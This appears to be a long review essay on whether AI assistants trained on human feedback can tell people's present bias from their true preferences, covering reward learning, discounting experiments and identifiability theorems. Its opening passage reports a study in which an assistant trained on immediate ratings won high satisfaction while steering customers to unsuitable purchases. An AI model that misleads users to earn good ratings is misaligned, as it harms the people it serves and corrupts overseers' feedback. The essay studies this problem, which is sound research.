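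The researchers scored how well customers did in the shops. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, if the customer needs 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

An assistant based on Llama-2-7B and trained on immediate ratings received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its simulated customers' average score was −0.71. The customers were very satisfied with conversations that usually led them to buy the wrong thing. Training on hindsight ratings lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the score to 0.18. When the researchers used the assistant's own model as the simulator, the score was still 0.12.

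Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use assistants based on Llama-3-8B. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked the assistant about three products, chose whether to buy one, and rated the service. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
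| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same first ratings, although one of them led most of its buyers to regret their purchase. A company that relied on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. Of the experiments here, this one gives the best evidence that badly timed feedback can produce a worse model and that better timing can help. The participants were real people, but the feedback used in training was simulated.

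However, the flaw was a false belief, not present bias. Participants learned the outcome within minutes, and those who needed 8K resolution had no reason to want a television without it. Once they knew the truth, they could all recognise a bad purchase by their original standard.

Hindsight would affect the gym-goer differently. Suppose an assistant tells her on Monday that she can go home, and before rating this advice she sees a simulation of the spring in which she is no fitter. She might now give the advice a low rating. If she already knew that skipping exercise would keep her unfit, the simulation has only moved her judgement to a time when the effort is no longer ahead of her, without correcting any false belief. Developers who called the new rating a correction would be siding with her later self.

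The method's guarantee also depends on exponential discounting. Liang and colleagues prove that if evaluators see the next N steps, ignoring everything later changes the estimated difference between two assistants by at most gamma^(N+1) × R/(1 − gamma), where gamma is the discount factor and R is the range of possible rewards at each step. With gamma at 0.9, R at 1 and N at 50, the error is below 0.05, compared with a total value of up to 10. Hyperbolic discounting can instead weight a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t), and these weights add up to infinity after any cut-off. If rewards continue indefinitely, no finite simulation gives a hyperbolic discounter the same guarantee.

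### Blaming the wrong decision

Hindsight helps only if people can tell what caused the outcome, and they often can't when feedback comes after a series of decisions. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied 26 people playing a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, players decided how many of their five aircraft to send to each area. Each person played six games and saw a final score at the end of each.

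The timing of the defence affected the score most, and players did best when they sent defending aircraft late and a few at a time. After a bad game, however, many players kept the same defence and delayed their attack, a change that mattered less. They were much less likely to do this after a good game (p = 0.002). Parakh and Feigh suggest that players blamed their losses on having too few aircraft in reserve and changed whatever seemed easiest to change. After heavy losses, players also shifted towards more cautious strategies overall.

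Evaluators who see simulated consequences might make similar errors. If a simulated customer follows a year of financial advice and ends up poorer, an evaluator may blame the riskiest-sounding suggestion when the real cause was a high fee. If evaluators react to losses as the players did, their ratings might also make an assistant too cautious. This is only an analogy, because the players were revising their own strategies and had 30 seconds to make each decision, with a new one due every minute.

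The objection hardly applies to the shopping experiment, where a customer makes one purchase and learns whether it has the feature she asked for. Evaluators there also judge whole conversations, so they needn't identify which sentence caused the harm. Developers can reduce the effect of bad luck by simulating many outcomes of the same advice and averaging the ratings, but this wouldn't help if most evaluators blamed the same wrong cause. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages, and suggest simulations that adapt as events unfold.

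Exercise, saving and smoking are processes of this kind. One evening at home has almost no effect on the gym-goer's fitness in the spring, so an accurate simulation of that evening's consequences would give her little reason to rate the advice poorly. To show her the harm, developers would have to simulate an assistant that tells her to go home every time she asks. She could then see that the pattern was bad for her, but the developers still couldn't tell from her rating on which evenings the assistant should have urged her to stay.

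## Whether people regard their own reversals as mistakes

Developers can't work out from consequences alone which evenings the gym-goer should have exercised, but they could ask her what she thinks. If she decides on reflection that going home was a mistake, anyone who defers to people's considered judgement has a reason to treat it as one. Researchers have rarely asked people this directly. They have more often measured how much people change their plans, whether people try to stop themselves from doing so, and whether impatient people are less happy.

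### Planning work and then putting it off

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks of deliberately dull work. Participants transcribed blurry Greek letters by clicking on a keyboard and completed rows in a game of Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute. In week 1, they divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at several exchange rates. At one rate, each task they did in week 2 spared them one and a half in week 3, while at another it spared them half a task. In week 2, they divided the tasks again without seeing their earlier answers. A random draw then picked one of their decisions, which they had to carry out to earn a 100-dollar bonus at the end.

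The main analysis covers 80 people. In week 1 they planned an average of 26.6 tasks for week 2, but on the day they chose 24.1, about 9% fewer. This corresponds to a present-bias factor of 0.89, meaning people counted next week's work as 11% less of a burden than the same work today. The effect was weaker in a second round, and the average reduction over both rounds was about 6%.

Participants in this experiment changed their minds over time, whereas those in a typical experiment choose for near and distant dates in one sitting. They may have had good reasons, such as finding the work harder than expected or being short of time. To limit the chance that the work surprised them, Augenblick and colleagues made everyone complete ten tasks of each job before every decision. Lack of time seems unlikely to explain much, because participants made their later decisions with an average of eight hours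 left before the deadline. People might still have planned too much work because they expected a freer week than they got, which would be a mistaken forecast rather than a change in what they wanted.

The researchers classified 56% of participants as present-biased about effort, but 29% tended to take on more immediate work than they had planned. A developer who assumed that every rater puts off work would therefore "correct" many people in the wrong direction.

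The average may also understate how strongly people are tempted when a choice is sure to take effect, because each decision on the day had only a 9% chance of counting. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when a choice was certain to take effect.

### Why choices about money can mislead

Augenblick and colleagues also asked their participants to divide 20 dollars between dates three or six weeks apart, and paid them in cash. The present-bias factor for money, where 1 means no present bias, was 0.97, or 0.99 when they used only the three-week delays. They could not distinguish the second figure from 1. Participants' present bias about money was almost uncorrelated with their present bias about work, with a correlation of −0.05.

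One explanation is that people don't have to spend money when they receive it. Someone who chooses 110 dollars tomorrow over 100 today can put tonight's dinner on a credit card. Her choice may therefore reflect the cost of borrowing rather than how she feels about waiting for a pleasure. She can't borrow an hour of transcription in the same way within the experiment.

Trust and convenience also affect choices about money. A participant may take a payment today because she doubts the experimenter will send the later one, or because she doesn't want to come back for it. Augenblick and colleagues cite several studies in which time inconsistency nearly disappeared on average once researchers made early and late payments equally reliable and easy to collect.

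A meta-analysis by Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer (2021) pooled experiments in which people divided rewards or work between dates. It also points to present bias on average, but less when the choices involve money. A rater's choice between 100 dollars today and 110 tomorrow is therefore a poor guide to how she would judge advice about exercise. Developers who want to detect present bias should look at choices about effort or immediate pleasures.

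### Choosing to be bound

In week 4, before the second round of work, Augenblick and colleagues offered participants a way to hold themselves to their plans. The random draw had previously picked the later decision nine times out of ten, and participants could now have it pick the earlier one that often instead. When neither option cost anything, 47 of the 80 (59%) chose to favour their earlier decision.

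That proportion alone is weak evidence, because 80 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in seven. It is more persuasive alongside the first-round results, in which the people who chose commitment had cut their planned work by an average of 3.6 tasks on the day, compared with 0.9 among those who preferred flexibility. The present-bias factor was 0.84 for the commitment group and 0.97 for the flexibility group. Some participants seem to have noticed their own tendency to postpone work and wanted to prevent it.

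Few participants would pay to prevent their reversals. When commitment cost 25 cents, 91% chose flexibility, and when it came with a 25-cent bonus, 90% chose commitment, so most people chose whichever option left them with more money. This doesn't show that they were content with their reversals, because only 3.6 tasks were at stake, or about three minutes of work. Augenblick and colleagues also warn that their list of prices may not have been suited to measuring such small differences.

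A larger problem for interpreting the result is that participants made this choice in week 4, before they did any of the work it affected, so their answers show what they wanted when planning. When those who had committed sat down to the extra work in week 5, nobody asked them whether they still endorsed the arrangement.

A lack of demand wouldn't show that someone endorses her reversals, because a naive gym-goer expects to exercise without a contract.

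### When the arithmetic is the problem

People who don't especially favor the present could also make choices that look hyperbolic if they found it hard to work out what a delayed payment was worth to them. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this with questions that required similar arithmetic but involved no waiting. An ordinary question might ask how much money today is worth as much as 50 dollars in twelve months. In the matching question, called an atemporal mirror, the 50 dollars shrinks by 4% twelve times and the participant receives the result immediately. The right answer is 50 × 0.96^12, or about 30.64 dollars, however patient she is, and any other answer is a mistake that can cost her money.

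The 500 participants answered 18 questions of each kind. In the mirrors, they undervalued payments that shrank only a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times. With delayed payments, the annual discount rate implied by their answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay. In the mirrors, the equivalent fall was 4.8 points, 86% as large. Although the mirrors involved no delay, fitting a quasi-hyperbolic model to those answers gave a present-bias factor of 0.85, which economists would normally take as strong evidence of present bias.

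To see how this can happen, suppose someone who finds the calculation too daunting gives an answer halfway between the correct value and half the original sum.

| Number of 4% cuts | Correct value | Her answer | Loss per cut that her answer implies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 96% | 73% | 27% |
| 12 | 61% | 56% | 4.8% |
| 84 | 3% | 27% | 1.6% |

Her answers don't change enough with the number of cuts, so she looks extremely impatient over one period and very patient over 84. If each cut were a month of delay, an economist would see the typical hyperbolic curve.

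Enke and colleagues found other signs of miscalculation. People's answers to the mirrors correlated at 0.34 with their answers to the matching questions about delay. That correlation is substantial for this kind of research, but it leaves most of the variation between people unexplained. When another group saw amounts or dates as algebraic expressions and had 25 seconds to answer, their choices became more hyperbolic. Forty dollars, for example, appeared as (4×8/2) + (8×9/2) − 12.

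The researchers also asked 645 people how certain they were that each choice reflected what a delayed payment was worth to them, and repeated some questions to check for consistency. Impatience declined with delay only a tenth as much in decisions that showed neither doubt nor inconsistency as in the rest. Enke and colleagues conclude that errors in valuing delayed payments cause at least 90% of the decline. These payments were hypothetical, but doubt and inconsistency also predicted hyperbolic choices among 500 people who chose between real food-delivery vouchers.

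The 90% figure seems overstated, because it relies on counting all doubt as a sign of error. Someone may hesitate because she is torn between a holiday now and a larger pension later, and a calculator wouldn't help her decide. The mirrors avoid this objection because each has a correct answer. They show that miscalculation can produce a hyperbolic curve, but someone who miscalculates might also care disproportionately about the present.

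Miscalculation is a much less convincing explanation for the workers who cut back on transcription. They faced the same exchange rates in week 2 as in week 1, so the arithmetic hadn't become harder. Enke and colleagues accept this limit. They find that complexity does not distort comparisons in which both dates are postponed by the same amount, and they recommend such comparisons for measuring present bias about money. Their findings therefore cast doubt on whether the hyperbolic curve describes what people want, but they don't explain why someone abandons a plan when the time comes to carry it out.

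The difference suggests an easy check for developers. When a rater favours a smaller, earlier payment, they could show her the interest rate she is turning down and let her answer again. If she changes her label, she has identified the error herself. Some people would probably welcome the help. Enke and Graeber report in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* that people who worried about choosing wrongly were twice as likely as others to become more patient when an expert advised it. But they may have been deferring to the expert without being persuaded, in which case an assistant could also mislead them. The check would be of little help to the gym-goer, because she already knows what she is giving up.

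### Showing people their own inconsistencies

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) came closer to asking people directly. The researchers used payments to encourage participants to report honestly which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let them reconsider.

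One standard rule of this kind is independence. It implies that someone who prefers a certain 30 dollars to an 80% chance of 45 dollars should also prefer a 25% chance of 30 dollars to a 20% chance of 45 dollars, because the second choice is the first with a 75% chance of getting nothing either way. Many people switch to the 45 dollars. The switch could be a slip, or it could reflect a reasonable liking for certainty that the rule doesn't account for. Participants' own reactions help distinguish these possibilities.

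Of about 110 participants, 60% wanted to follow all six standard rules. To check that people weren't approving everything they read, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered control rules, and 64.5% of participants selected none of them. Many participants then revised their lottery choices to fit the rules they had endorsed. In a 2019 version of the paper, Nielsen and Rehbeck took this to show that most violations in their sample were mistakes.

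That interpretation is reasonable, but pointing out a conflict puts some pressure on people to remove it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the existing methods as involving some "education" or "preaching". Participants could resist the pressure by revising the rule instead of the choice, but someone who has just agreed that a rule sounds sensible may be embarrassed to abandon it a few minutes later.

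All these choices concern risk, not time. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, only a handful of experiments have tested whether people who break such rules do so by mistake, and the two main approaches it describes both use lotteries. No comparable experiment on preference reversals over time seems to have become established. The lottery results can't substitute for one, because a participant who compares two lottery choices makes both in the same sitting and from the same position, whereas the gym-goer makes one choice in advance and the other when the effort is about to start.

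Researchers could adapt the transcription experiment to test whether participants regard their own reversals as mistakes. In week 1, they would ask participants whether they wanted to follow a rule such as "don't postpone planned work unless you learn something new". In week 2, they would show each participant her original plan beside her new one and let her keep either plan or withdraw her support for the rule. They would ask again after week 3, when all the work was finished. A participant who rejected her postponement on all three occasions would be calling it a mistake even while she was tempted. If she rejected it only in week 1 and after week 3, the experiment would record the conflict between her selves at different times without resolving it.

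### Whether impatient people are less happy

Some philosophers and economists judge a time preference by how it affects a person's life, whether or not she thinks she made a mistake. They expect people who favour the near future to end up worse off, since such people give up larger benefits later for smaller ones now. Researchers have linked steep discounting to smoking, lower savings and less exercise.

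*Do time-biases promote or frustrate wellbeing?* tests this expectation with 930 people in the United States. Participants imagined working for a company whose food dispenser normally produces bland meals but will serve one special lunch during a three-year contract. The special lunch was their favourite for half the participants and their most disliked for the rest. They could say that they preferred to have it tomorrow, that they preferred to have it in three months, or that they had no preference. Preferring the favourite lunch tomorrow counts as near bias, the philosophers' term for caring more about events because they are nearer.

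Participants also completed five questionnaires on optimism, life satisfaction, recent positive and negative feelings, general happiness, and psychological wellbeing, including self-acceptance and a sense of control over their lives. The analysis found no association between near bias and any of these measures. For example, among people who imagined their favourite lunch, those who wanted it tomorrow scored an average of 19.99 for life satisfaction, on a scale from 5 to 35, while those with no preference scored 19.73.

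This is weak evidence that near bias is harmless. Both lunches were equally good, so people lost nothing by choosing the earlier one. A person may prefer the earlier option only when the options are equally good, and that preference would never make her poorer or less healthy. *Do time-biases promote or frustrate wellbeing?* acknowledges this problem and also cites a 2020 study by Kennedy in which people with lower discount rates were more satisfied with their lives. Kennedy asked how much money people would give up to avoid waiting, so his results may partly reflect their financial circumstances.

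Even a clear correlation would not show that near bias makes people unhappy. Poverty might cause both impatience and unhappiness, and insurance or a supportive family might protect impatient people from the consequences of their choices. People's answers also depend on when they are asked. Someone who has just put off a painful dental appointment may feel satisfied today, although she will suffer more next year.

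The most serious limitation for studying reversals is that participants made only one choice. Someone who prefers her favourite lunch tomorrow may discount exponentially and never change a plan. To learn whether reversals harm people, researchers would have to identify who abandons plans, as Augenblick and colleagues did, and then follow them for years.

### When the tests disagree

Seeking commitment, rejecting a choice on reflection and ending up worse off are different signs of error, and the same person may show one without the others. A naive gym-goer won't sign a commitment contract, but if an assistant showed her that she had skipped nineteen of her last twenty planned sessions, she might well decide she had been making a mistake, even if she was as happy as her friends who exercise.

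A contented smoker shows the opposite combination. He wants no help and would stand by his habit after reading all the medical evidence, but it may still shorten his life. Anyone who calls his smoking an error has to rely either on a standard of wellbeing he doesn't share or on an argument that caring less about one's future is irrational even for someone who sees nothing wrong with it.

People may also ask for commitment to prevent a choice that they wouldn't consider a mistake on reflection. A student may ask for a strict deadline because she thinks conscientious students do, then conclude afterwards that the extra week she wanted would have improved her essay. Enke and colleagues cite research suggesting that noise or confusion can also create apparent demand for commitment. Noise or confusion doesn't easily explain why the workers who postponed the most were the ones who chose to be bound,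 but it is a reason not to treat every request for a contract as a considered judgment.

The labels developers corrected would therefore depend on the test they chose. If they corrected reversals only for users who ask for commitment, they would respect people who already know their own habits but would not help those who keep expecting to behave differently next time. If they instead corrected a choice only after the user disowned it, they could also help some of this second group, provided they showed users their past choices and let them defend them.

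## Whether choices alone can separate a bias from a preference

In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong proved that observing people's choices, for however long, cannot show which ones were lapses unless the observer also assumes something about how people go wrong. They argued that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy for ambiguous evidence, doesn't solve this problem. Developers might still prefer observation to asking users which choices they disown, because asking takes time and the answers depend on when and how someone asks.

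### One set of actions, several explanations

An explanation of a person's behaviour pairs a set of rewards with a behavioural model, and it fits if applying the model to the rewards produces what she does. Mindermann and Armstrong generously assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so he has nothing left to learn from her actions.

Suppose the gym-goer buys a membership and then goes home. At least four explanations fit, if going home is worth 0 in all of them:

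| Explanation | How she chooses | What she values | Best outcome for her, ignoring delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitness | Naive hyperbolic discounting | Buying −1, exercising −16, the benefits 30 | Buy and exercise |
| Card | Perfect planning | Buying 1, exercising −1, the benefits 0 | Buy and go home |
| Reversed | As in the fitness explanation, but she takes whatever looks worst | Buying 1, exercising 16, the benefits −30 | Buy and go home |
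| Habit | She does this whatever she values | Nothing | All the same |

Under the card explanation, she likes owning a membership card but has no interest in using it. Under the reversed explanation, she hates being fit but always picks the option that seems worst to her, so the two reversals cancel out. An assistant that believed the fitness explanation would urge her to exercise, which would be the worst outcome if the reversed explanation were true.

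Further observation could count against the card explanation, for instance if she turned down a free card from another gym. But the reversed explanation and the fitness explanation predict the same action in every situation, so any observation that counts against the reversed one also counts against the fitness one.

The habit explanation extends to a general proof that the gym-goer's behaviour rules out no rewards. Any rewards, such as a passion for stamps, fit her behaviour perfectly when paired with a behavioural model that ignores rewards and simply outputs what she does. Mindermann and Armstrong call this proof trivial, but its consequence is serious. Whatever an assistant does for her, there are rewards on which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest shortfall that any assistant could have on any rewards. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that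 nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

A natural reply is that three of these explanations are absurd and a good scientist would reject them as needlessly complicated. Mindermann and Armstrong test this by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. This measure, known as Kolmogorov complexity, is a standard way to formalize Occam's razor.

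Their argument compares every explanation with a plain description of the behaviour. Any explanation that fits can be turned into such a description by adding a short instruction to apply its model to its rewards, so no fitting explanation can be much shorter than the description. But a few more instructions can also turn the description into an absurd explanation. One such explanation, the habit explanation, sets all rewards to zero and uses a model that ignores them. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and assumes that she takes the highest immediate reward. A third reverses the sign of those rewards and assumes that she takes the lowest.

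Suppose the shortest fitting explanation takes a million characters of code, and the extra instructions take 300. The absurd explanations then need at most 1,000,300 characters, so simplicity gives almost no reason to reject them. The reversed explanation only adds two minus signs to the code for the fitness explanation.

The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is a single character. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore restrict the result to languages in which the extra instructions are short, as they are in ordinary ones. They also find that measures of complexity that count running time don't solve the problem. Requiring the model and the rewards to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd pairs they constructed, but would probably still allow other pairs that mix those three.

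They go further and suggest that an explanation most people would find sensible is more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify the strength of every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer only informal support for this conjecture. But the problem remains even if the conjecture is false, because if the explanations are equally complex, the observer still can't tell whether the gym-goer loves being fit or hates it.

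### When the observer already knows the bias

Developers might avoid this problem by taking the behavioural model from psychology. Skalse and Abate examine how much that would help. They assume that the observer has to infer only the person's rewards, and already knows her discount function, how noisy her choices are, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or resolute.

Skalse and Abate use the same form of choice rule as Evans and colleagues, with the probability of each action proportional to exp(beta × value). Adding c to the value of every option in a situation multiplies each exponential by exp(beta × c). This factor cancels, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change. Two sets of rewards therefore produce the same behaviour if, in each situation, the values they give differ by the same amount for every option. For naive and sophisticated agents, Skalse and Abate prove that these are the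 only differences that behaviour can't reveal. They call such a change potential shaping, after a similar result for exponential discounting. The observer can choose a different shift for every situation and then calculate matching rewards by working backwards from the end. Skalse and Abate leave the exact result for resolute agents open, because a resolute agent keeps to her initial preferences and so may act differently in the same situation depending on when she reaches it.

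The gym example has five rewards: for going home at the start, buying a membership, going home as a member, exercising, and enjoying the benefits. However many times an observer watches her choose, they can infer only two numbers: how much she values one option over the other at the start, and how much she does so once she is a member. This leaves three degrees of freedom in the rewards.

This freedom is enough to hide what she wants. With the rewards in the fitness explanation, a naive discounter values buying 1 more than going home, but once she is a member, she values exercising 1 less than going home. With the rewards in the card explanation, the same discounter values buying at 1, because she plans to go home afterwards, and exercising as a member at −1, so the differences are the same. With beta at 1, a woman with either set of rewards buys 73% of the time and, once a member, exercises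 27% of the time. Yet without discounting, exercising is best for the first woman and going home is best for the second. Their actions also don't show whether they bought the card planning to exercise.

Skalse and Abate use a similar construction to prove the general result. Suppose someone can stop now or continue towards a reward t steps later, which she weights by d(t). If we add x to the reward for stopping and x/d(t) to the later reward, she discounts the later addition back to x, so both options gain equally and her behaviour stays the same. If an assistant used a different weight D(t), the later option would gain x × D(t)/d(t). For example, if d(t) is 1/4 and x is 10, the later reward rises by 40. An assistant that ignored delay would count all 40, against a gain of 10 for stopping. A large enough x, positive or negative, can reverse what the assistant recommends.

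They prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in almost every environment where actions affect what happens next, provided that the two discount functions treat the first step of delay differently. The ambiguity matters most to developers who want to remove the gym-goer's discounting and recommend what she would choose without it, because they need to know which rewards are hers. A system that only had to predict what she would do in the same setting could use either set of rewards, because both give the same predictions.

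The theorems apply to environments with finitely many situations and actions in which every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. Skalse and Abate need a limit like this because an endless stream of rewards could have infinite value under hyperbolic discounting. The limit is a mild restriction, since human lives are finite. But no situation can recur within an episode, so a model of a daily habit must treat each day as a new situation.

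A more important limit is that the theorems prove only that misleading rewards exist, not that they are plausible. The woman could have bought her gym membership because she wanted the card, but hardly anyone does that. An observer who dismisses this explanation because it is so rare is using knowledge about people that he didn't get from watching her.

### What other evidence would add

Watching her in a different setting could help. Suppose the gym offers her a free class on Sunday, with no membership card and no way to cancel. If she wants to be fit, the booking is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 to her and she accepts. If she only wanted a card, it is worth −1/2 and she declines. Skalse and Abate cite research on combining several environments in this way, although it assumes exponential discounting. The method also assumes that her rewards and her way of choosing stay the same between settings.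 And it can't rule out the reversed explanation, which also predicts that she will accept.

Looking at how someone reaches a decision could also help separate a bias from a preference. Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice, who calls Bob's bet at poker while holding a strong hand. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. If her decision procedure calculated the odds from the cards and called when they favoured her, that would suggest that she wants money. If it judged the odds from Bob's manner and called when they were against her, that would suggest that she wants to lose. But an observer would have to know which parts of the procedure represented the odds, and the parts of a human brain aren't labelled.

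RLHF learns from comparisons rather than from watching people act, and its standard method makes discounting especially hard to detect. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied the usual assumption that a rater prefers whichever stretch of behaviour contains more reward. In the best-known applications to language models, each stretch is a single step, because the whole response counts as one action. Discounting only affects rewards from the second step onward. With only one step, every discount factor implies the same preferences, so no number of comparisons can identify the rater's.

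A rater's impatience can affect which response she prefers, but the data can't show how much of a response's score comes from what she values and how much comes from the delay.

Knox and colleagues propose that raters instead judge a stretch of behavior by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available. Suppose exercising gives a reward of −16 now and 30 one step later, while going home gives 0. A rater who compared only the rewards in the first step would prefer going home, whatever her discount factor, gamma. If she judged by regret, she would compare 0 with −16 + 30 × gamma and prefer exercising whenever gamma was above about 0.53, so her preference would carry some information about gamma.

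Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, the regret model identifies rewards and a discount factor that lead to the same best actions as the true ones. They also collected comparisons from people who watched a delivery game on a grid, and the regret model predicted these better than the standard model did. But the proof assumes that raters judge by regret, discount exponentially, and know which actions are best, whereas the gym-goer's view of the best action changes between Sunday and Monday.

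### Learning the bias from data

The theorems leave open how well an algorithm might do with modest assumptions. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how people plan, so that nobody had to specify people's biases. They simulated people moving around small grids with rewarding and penalising squares. Some were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and each type had a version that made random errors.

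The researchers tried two ways around the ambiguity. In one, they first trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then had it infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other, they first trained it to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted its model of the person and its estimate of the rewards together. The table shows what share of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards. It also shows how often the network correctly predicted what naive discounters with random errors would do on new grids.

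| Method | Reward earned, all simulated people | Reward earned, noisy naive discounters | Actions predicted, noisy naive discounters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% | 52.8% | 56.6% |
| Assume random error only | 79.7% | 77.3% | 59.8% |
| Learn the bias from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 98.5% | 60.4% |
| Learn the bias, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
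| Learn the bias with no starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 68.5% |

Knowing some of the rewards helped a great deal with the noisy naive discounters. But the network with no starting point predicted their actions best while learning almost nothing about what they wanted. This seems to be a practical case of Mindermann and Armstrong's result that a model can fit behaviour very well even if it separates wants from biases incorrectly. Developers therefore can't use predictive accuracy to check whether a correction has found someone's real preferences.

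Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed, mainly because the neural network was a poor planner. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm recovered rewards worth 98.1% of the maximum, compared with about 87% for the networks that learned the bias. The exact algorithm wrongly assumed that naive discounters were rational, but it still reached 96.1% when they made no random errors. It reached only 47.7% when they did. Better networks than those of 2019 might plan more accurately, but they would still need known rewards or a starting point.

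### How a bias can reveal what someone wants

A bias can help an observer infer someone's preferences if the observer models the bias correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars whether she cares a little or a lot about speed, so an observer can't infer her preference from her behaviour. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed leaves the road to overtake, while one who cares less merges. An observer who knew how far ahead the drivers looked removed about half of the uncertainty about which of four sets of rewards they had when they looked three steps ahead, but almost none when they looked seven steps ahead.

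Chan and colleagues found the same effect in small artificial environments, where they altered the standard planning equation to produce different biases. With enough data, every type they tried except a model of loss aversion was more informative than perfect rationality at some strength. Similarly, the walker in Evans and colleagues' experiment who takes a detour around the doughnut shop reveals more than a walker who wasn't tempted, who would have taken the direct route to the café.

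When Chan and colleagues modeled biased people as rational apart from random error, the inferences about their preferences were often less accurate than the initial guess, so using the wrong model can be worse than learning nothing. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because she can't see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes she considered both infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one. The same mistake could lead a developer to conclude that someone who never saves doesn't care about retirement.

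In many cases the observer needed to know only the type of bias and could guess its strength. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness gave better results than assuming random error. This is encouraging for developers who know roughly how people discount but can't measure each user's k.

These results seem to conflict with Skalse and Abate's, but the simulated observers started with much more information. In one environment, Chan and colleagues considered only 25 possible sets of rewards, with values from 0 to 4 for each of two goals. None of these sets described someone who wanted to avoid the goals, so the equivalent of the reversed explanation was excluded. Skalse and Abate allow any rewards, so most of the ambiguity they describe comes from possibilities that Chan and colleagues left out. A short list is reasonable when the designers wrote the rewards themselves, but with real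 people, someone has to decide which rewards to include.

Chan and colleagues explain that they didn't use real people because testing an inference about what someone wants requires knowing those wants independently, and researchers could learn them only by interpreting what the person does or reports. If their theory of the person's biases was wrong, the test would contain the same error and might still appear to succeed. Shah and colleagues used simulations for a similar reason, and tests of debiased reward models use questions whose answers are fixed in advance.

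### Assumptions that could close the gap

People often agree about what someone else wants. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must therefore share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards a person is likely to have and which behaviour counts as approximately rational. When someone tries to correct a bias, a normative assumption determines which choices count as mistakes.

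Some assumptions are easy to accept. If people usually act in ways that serve their aims, the reversed explanation is almost certainly false. If people rarely value a plastic card for itself, the card explanation is almost certainly false too. But neither assumption settles the dispute about Monday evening. The gym-goer may want the same things throughout and give too much weight to immediate effort, or her wants may change, so that on Monday she really does want to rest more than she wants to be fit. Both explanations are psychologically plausible, and both can predict everything she does. Developers would need one of several more controversial assumptions to choose between them.

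Developers could count a choice as a mistake if the person regrets it. If someone skips the gym on Monday to see friends and says on Tuesday that she wishes she had exercised, this suggests that Monday's choice was a lapse. But this assumes that her wishes on Tuesday show what she wants more accurately than her wishes on Monday did. She might also have regretted exercising if it meant missing the evening with her friends, and developers would have to decide whether that regret counted equally.

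Commitments are harder to dismiss than stated intentions. But if a gym-goer signs a contract that penalises leaving early and later wants to be released, the contract supports a correction only if developers assume that her earlier wish to bind herself should count for more than her later one.

Her stated goals would quickly show whether she wants fitness or a card. Using them to correct her choices requires further assuming that a general aim such as "get fit" outranks a particular decision to rest. People's accounts of their own values are also unstable. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which changing the order of the questions changed the answers.

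Developers could instead ask onlookers, as Evans and colleagues did, and treat a choice as a mistake if most of them consider it one. Onlookers don't share the person's temptation, but they bring their own ideas of what is reasonable. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after reading an argument. An assistant that relied on onlookers might therefore correct the same user differently depending on which country the onlookers came from.

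Researchers can measure how often people regret their choices, keep their commitments or agree about a friend's mistake. They can also find out which assumption most users would accept, which is a good reason for developers to prefer that assumption. But even if a survey found that 90% of users trusted their Sunday plans, it wouldn't show that they were right to. To justify a correction from the survey, developers would also have to assume that people's trust in a plan gives it authority.

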